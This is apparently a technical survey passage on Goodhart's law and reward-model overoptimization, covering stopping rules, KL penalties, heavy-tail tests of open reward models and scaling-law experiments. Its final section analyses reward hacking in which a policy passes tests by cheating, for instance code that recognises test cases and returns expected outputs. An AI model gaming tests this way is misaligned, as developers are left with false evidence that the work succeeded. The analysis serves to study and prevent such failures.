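*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on how often true reward falls as a proxy is optimized more strongly. The environments were gridworlds, a cliff-walking task, random environments and tree-shaped ones. For each environment, the researchers drew two random reward functions, used the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by moving in stages from the first to the second. They then increased the optimization of each proxy step by step. True reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends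 on how they drew the rewards, and a proxy that a person designs may differ from the true reward in other ways. A drop from the peak also doesn't mean the final policy was worse than the initial one.

With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The losses were smaller for proxies closer to the true reward. The paper recommends the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

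The rule requires an upper limit on θ instead of assumptions about tails and independence. If the limit is too high, training stops too soon but remains safe. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the rule does no better than unrestricted optimization. A designer can estimate the correlation r from the base policy's own behavior, but θ also depends on errors in states that the base policy rarely or never visits. To limit θ, the designer therefore has to know something about V in the unfamiliar states that optimization might reach. The rule also needs the policy's visit counts, and in large environments estimating them takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

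## Do learned reward models meet the assumptions of these theorems?

Most guarantees for limited optimization require some knowledge of the proxy's error, such as its variance or its correlation with true utility. For a learned reward model, the average error on answers sampled from the base policy is the easiest to measure. Researchers have also checked whether reward models' scores are heavy-tailed and whether optimizing those scores lowers true utility.

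### What a low average error guarantees

Suppose true utility V and the reward model's score U both run from 0 to 1, and let ε be the root-mean-square error under the base policy. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as in the chi-squared bounds, the average size of the error under any other policy π is at most ε√(1 + χ²). Let π* be the policy with the highest true utility. If the trained policy π scores at least as high as π* on the proxy, then

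$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V] \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_0)}+\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\right).$$

If ε = 0.01 and two policies each pick at random from some 1% of the base policy's answers, the loss is at most 0.2. If the trained policy instead picks from a millionth of those answers, the bound exceeds 10, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proves a related bound for methods that sample several answers and favor the high-scoring ones, and this bound also accounts for the limited number of samples. However, one of its terms multiplies the average size of the reward itself, so the bound can stay large even when the reward model is perfect. For example, if 99% of answers are worth 0.9, the rest are worth 1, and the policy always picks an answer worth 1, the bound on its loss is about 8.9 even though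 the actual loss is zero.

A reward model with low average error can still fail under strong optimization. Suppose every ordinary answer is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5, but one answer in 10,000 is worthless and scores 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, yet the policy that maximizes the score always gives the worthless answer.

If there were finitely many possible answers, a small enough root-mean-square error ε would rule this out. When every answer has a base probability of at least q, no single error can exceed ε/√q. But individual 100-token texts can have probabilities around 2 in 10²². For this bound to guarantee that every error on such texts is below 0.1, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹².

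A KL penalty reduces the accuracy required. In the same example, the worthless answer makes up half of the optimal policy's answers when its base probability is about exp(−0.5/β).

| Weight β of the penalty | Base probability at which the worthless answer reaches one half | Root-mean-square error it causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.000004 |
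| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹¹ |

At β = 0.1, an ordinary accuracy test would detect the flaw. At β = 0.05, a test on 10,000 answers would miss it about 64% of the time, and at β = 0.02 no feasible test on the base policy's answers would find it. So regularization makes a low measured error sufficient only when the penalty is strong.

### Collecting comparisons from the policy in training

Developers can instead measure the error on the behavior that optimization produces. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts with a hand-written reward function and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, an algorithm finds the best policy for the current reward, and a person compares that policy's behavior with a reference policy's. The algorithm then updates the correction to fit the person's preferences.

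The correction could fit such comparisons by raising the reward for the preferred behavior or by lowering it for the other. The method favors lowering it, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that rewards something too highly. It also discourages corrections to behavior that the original reward already ranked correctly. The method gradually weakens both tendencies, in case the original reward's mistakes are of another kind.

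The two-room robot with the arrivals sensor shows how this can work. "Swap rooms" is the best policy for the sensor, and "stay put" can be the reference policy. For runs that start in the kitchen, the sensor gives "swap rooms" a return of 2/3 and "stay put" a return of 0, but the designer prefers "stay put". If the correction penalizes leaving the kitchen, the penalty must exceed 0.5 to reverse the sensor's ranking. With such a penalty, "always go to the kitchen", which maximizes V, also has the highest corrected reward, so this one comparison is enough to repair the proxy.

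But the correction could instead reduce the reward for arrivals until it is negative, which would also make "swap rooms" score below "stay put". "Stay put" would then tie for first place with "always go to the hall", which has a true utility of 0, so the robot would need more comparisons.

The paper's regret theorem covers a variant that sometimes compares other policies, choosing the most different of those that might still be optimal. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a true return that is linear in known features of each run. The theorem's bound on the total loss of true utility over all rounds matches the bound for an earlier preference-based method, up to constant factors. This bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Early policies can still be bad, and someone has to run them safely to collect the comparisons.

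On reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good policies.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

The heavy-tail theorems would matter most if real reward models sometimes gave enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues looked for such scores in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B.

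They sampled 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and recorded the scores. They also had the language model Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens, and scored these with Starling. They examined the scores with histograms, plots comparing them to a normal or exponential distribution, and the Hill estimator. The Hill estimator divides each value above a cutoff by the cutoff, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power-law tail of 1/xᵏ, the estimate approaches 1/k as the cutoff rises.

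The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. On Llama's text, the exponential plot bent in the direction of a lighter-than-exponential tail, and the Hill estimator did not stabilize. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and the Hill estimator was around 0.20 for the highest values, which would correspond to a tail of 1/x⁵. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's text, since nobody would use random tokens as a base policy.

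Sampling rarely finds the most extreme outputs, so they also searched for them directly with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, while Llama's average was −0.33. But Llama's probability of writing that sequence was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, or roughly 1 in 24,000 for each token. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 in average reward. (The paper's printed formulas have sign errors, but these results are correct.) If the rewards are roughly normal, the best policy at that divergence would gain about 5.2 standard deviations. A policy that always wrote the sequence would beat Llama on the penalized reward only if β were below about 0.002.

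This is good evidence, though not proof, that Starling has no easy exploit of the kind the theorem describes. The search maximized reward alone, whereas a dangerous output combines high reward with a base probability that isn't too small. A sample of 16,000 can also miss a heavy tail. If scores are normal except for one answer in 100,000, whose score has a Pareto distribution, the reward is heavy-tailed, but the sample has an 85% chance of containing no such answer.

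A light-tailed reward doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed, because true utility and the error could both have heavy tails that cancel in their sum. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. This cancellation can't happen if true utility is bounded, because the reward and the error then differ by a bounded amount.

### How reliable are estimates of tails?

Measurements of tails can also mislead even when the sample includes extreme values. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested this on toxicity scores for text from four language models. The scores don't come from reward models, but estimating their tails raises the same statistical problems. Zhou estimated the tail index, which is 1/k for a power-law tail of 1/xᵏ, zero for normal and exponential tails, and negative for many bounded distributions.

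In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the index was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it. The estimate used only the top 5% of scores, which was just 100 values in the pilot. The pilot's fitted curve had still passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

The scores from all four models were probabilities between 0 and 1, so they couldn't have heavy tails. Yet Zhou also found indices between 0.9 and 1.2 for them, which would normally indicate very heavy tails. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and looked at the top 1%, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0.

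The relevant scale for a reward model is the one used to train the policy. If the reward is a probability, it is bounded no matter how heavy the tail of the log-odds is, but if the reward is the log-odds themselves, it may be unbounded.

The top 5% of Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 sequences is 800 values. By the formula that Zhou uses, an index estimated from 800 values has a standard error of about 0.035 when the true index is zero, so zero would be hard to distinguish from 0.05. Even an index of zero wouldn't rule out heavy tails, because log-normal distributions and Weibull distributions with θ below 1 have a tail index of zero but are heavy-tailed in the sense that the theorems require. The exponential plot is more useful here, because such distributions eventually bend away from the exponential in the heavy-tailed direction.

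### The 2022 experiments on overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true utility changes when a policy optimizes a learned reward. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the source of true utility. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized against each proxy, by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold score.

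The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where R is the gain in gold score over the base policy, and α and β are fitted constants (β here isn't the weight of a KL penalty). Differentiating the curves gives their peaks.

| | Best of n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
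| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

They chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL divergence), then confirmed it with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so gold scores fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

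Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve its gold score, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Why did true utility fall?

With independent normal errors, the optimal policy's gain in true utility is proportional to d, so it never falls as d increases. Gao and colleagues showed that true utility would also always rise with the proxy score under such errors, and concluded that their experiments must involve something other than independent normal errors.

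They attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. The error therefore depends on features of the answer, such as length, that also affect true utility.

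Kwa and colleagues also attribute the fall to dependence, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones don't.

The best-of-n curve could help distinguish between these explanations. With independent errors, choosing the best of n can't reduce expected utility below its base value, however heavy the tail. The fitted curve falls below that value once KL exceeds four times its value at the curve's peak. If the fit still holds at that KL, heavy tails alone can't explain the results, and the errors must depend on utility. If utility stops falling before it reaches the base value, either explanation is possible.

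In all such experiments, the gold model is itself a learned reward, so the measurements miss any difference between it and what people want. Gao and colleagues also didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain rises by βd ln k. The highest possible gain with k rounds is then k times the highest gain with one. This growth can't continue for long, because the formula assumes that every round has as much room for improvement as the first. They also expect the formula to hold only up to some number of rounds.

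### What later experiments found

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of true utility. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in √KL did about as well. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. This supports dependence as the explanation, since length affects both the score and the quality of an answer.

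Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with newer models to find out how much preference data matters. They took gold scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then optimized each proxy's score, either by choosing the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers or by reweighting the same answers as the optimal policy under a KL penalty would.

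With both methods, the highest gold score grew roughly like √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, ln M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80%. The first two are too close to tell apart for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better than ln M when the labels had no noise.

Their theory explains why returns diminish so quickly. It assumes that gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

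$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The KL term is the familiar limit for light-tailed rewards. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the policy can do no better than the best relevant one. If every response is relevant to every prompt, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should be about ln(pM), and that a larger budget risks overoptimization. Their theorem supports a limit on useful optimization but doesn't explain why gold reward would decline past that limit. The proxy in their proof equals the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy that raises the proxy also raises the expected gold reward. With a larger KL budget, gold reward would level off in this model but wouldn't fall. A decline requires a proxy that estimates gold reward less well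 from the same comparisons, as a trained neural network presumably does.

Hsu and colleagues tested three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reward scores scaled to between 0 and 1. True utility was whether the final answer was correct. As the number of candidate answers rose from 1 to 1,024, choosing the highest-scoring one typically improved accuracy and then reduced it. A softer choice, using the exponential weights that a KL penalty produces, also eventually reduced accuracy.

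The scores are bounded, so the cause can't be a heavy tail in the sense of the theorems. As with the grader that scores from 1 to 10, the error has to depend on true utility. Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tails" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. In their model of a very heavy tail, with their tail parameter at 10, about 63% of answers are within 0.01 of the highest possible score. They recommend more cautious selection for such prompts. Their method, which adjusts its caution to each prompt, avoided the decline and was more accurate than a method that was always cautious.

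Another possible response is to change the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limits on Rényi divergence, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²), keep the expected reward finite for Weibull tails where a KL limit does not. In their experiments, the stricter divergences in this family reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to the stronger reward model's evaluation than KL did.

### Rewards from tests and graders

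When a program can check an answer, developers can replace the reward model with a test that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This reward can't exceed 1, so it has no tail. But a policy can still pass by cheating, for instance with code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

Suppose the base policy solves a task honestly with probability c and passes by cheating with probability h. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every pass by the same factor, so the ratio of honest to cheating passes doesn't change. As the penalty weakens, the share of honest answers approaches c/(c + h). The figures below use β = 0.1.

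| Task | Honest passes before | Cheating before | Honest passes after | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 0.01% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 87% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 96% |

The same small tendency to cheat is nearly harmless on the easy task, but cheating becomes the main behaviour on the other two. If cheating is no worse than failing, true utility still rises on the hard task, because the policy solves it far more often than before. But if an honest pass is worth 1, a failure 0 and a cheat −1, expected utility on the hard task falls from about −0.001 to −0.79. Clipping the reward would make no difference, because cheats and honest solutions already get the same score.

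Developers can estimate the proportion before training by reading some of the base policy's passing answers. They can also remove tasks that the base policy almost never solves honestly. These precautions are less reliable for a real network than for the optimal policy in this calculation. The network uses the same parameters for every task, so a cheat that is rewarded on hard tasks may spread to easy ones. Training in small steps can also lead to cheats that the base policy would almost never produce.
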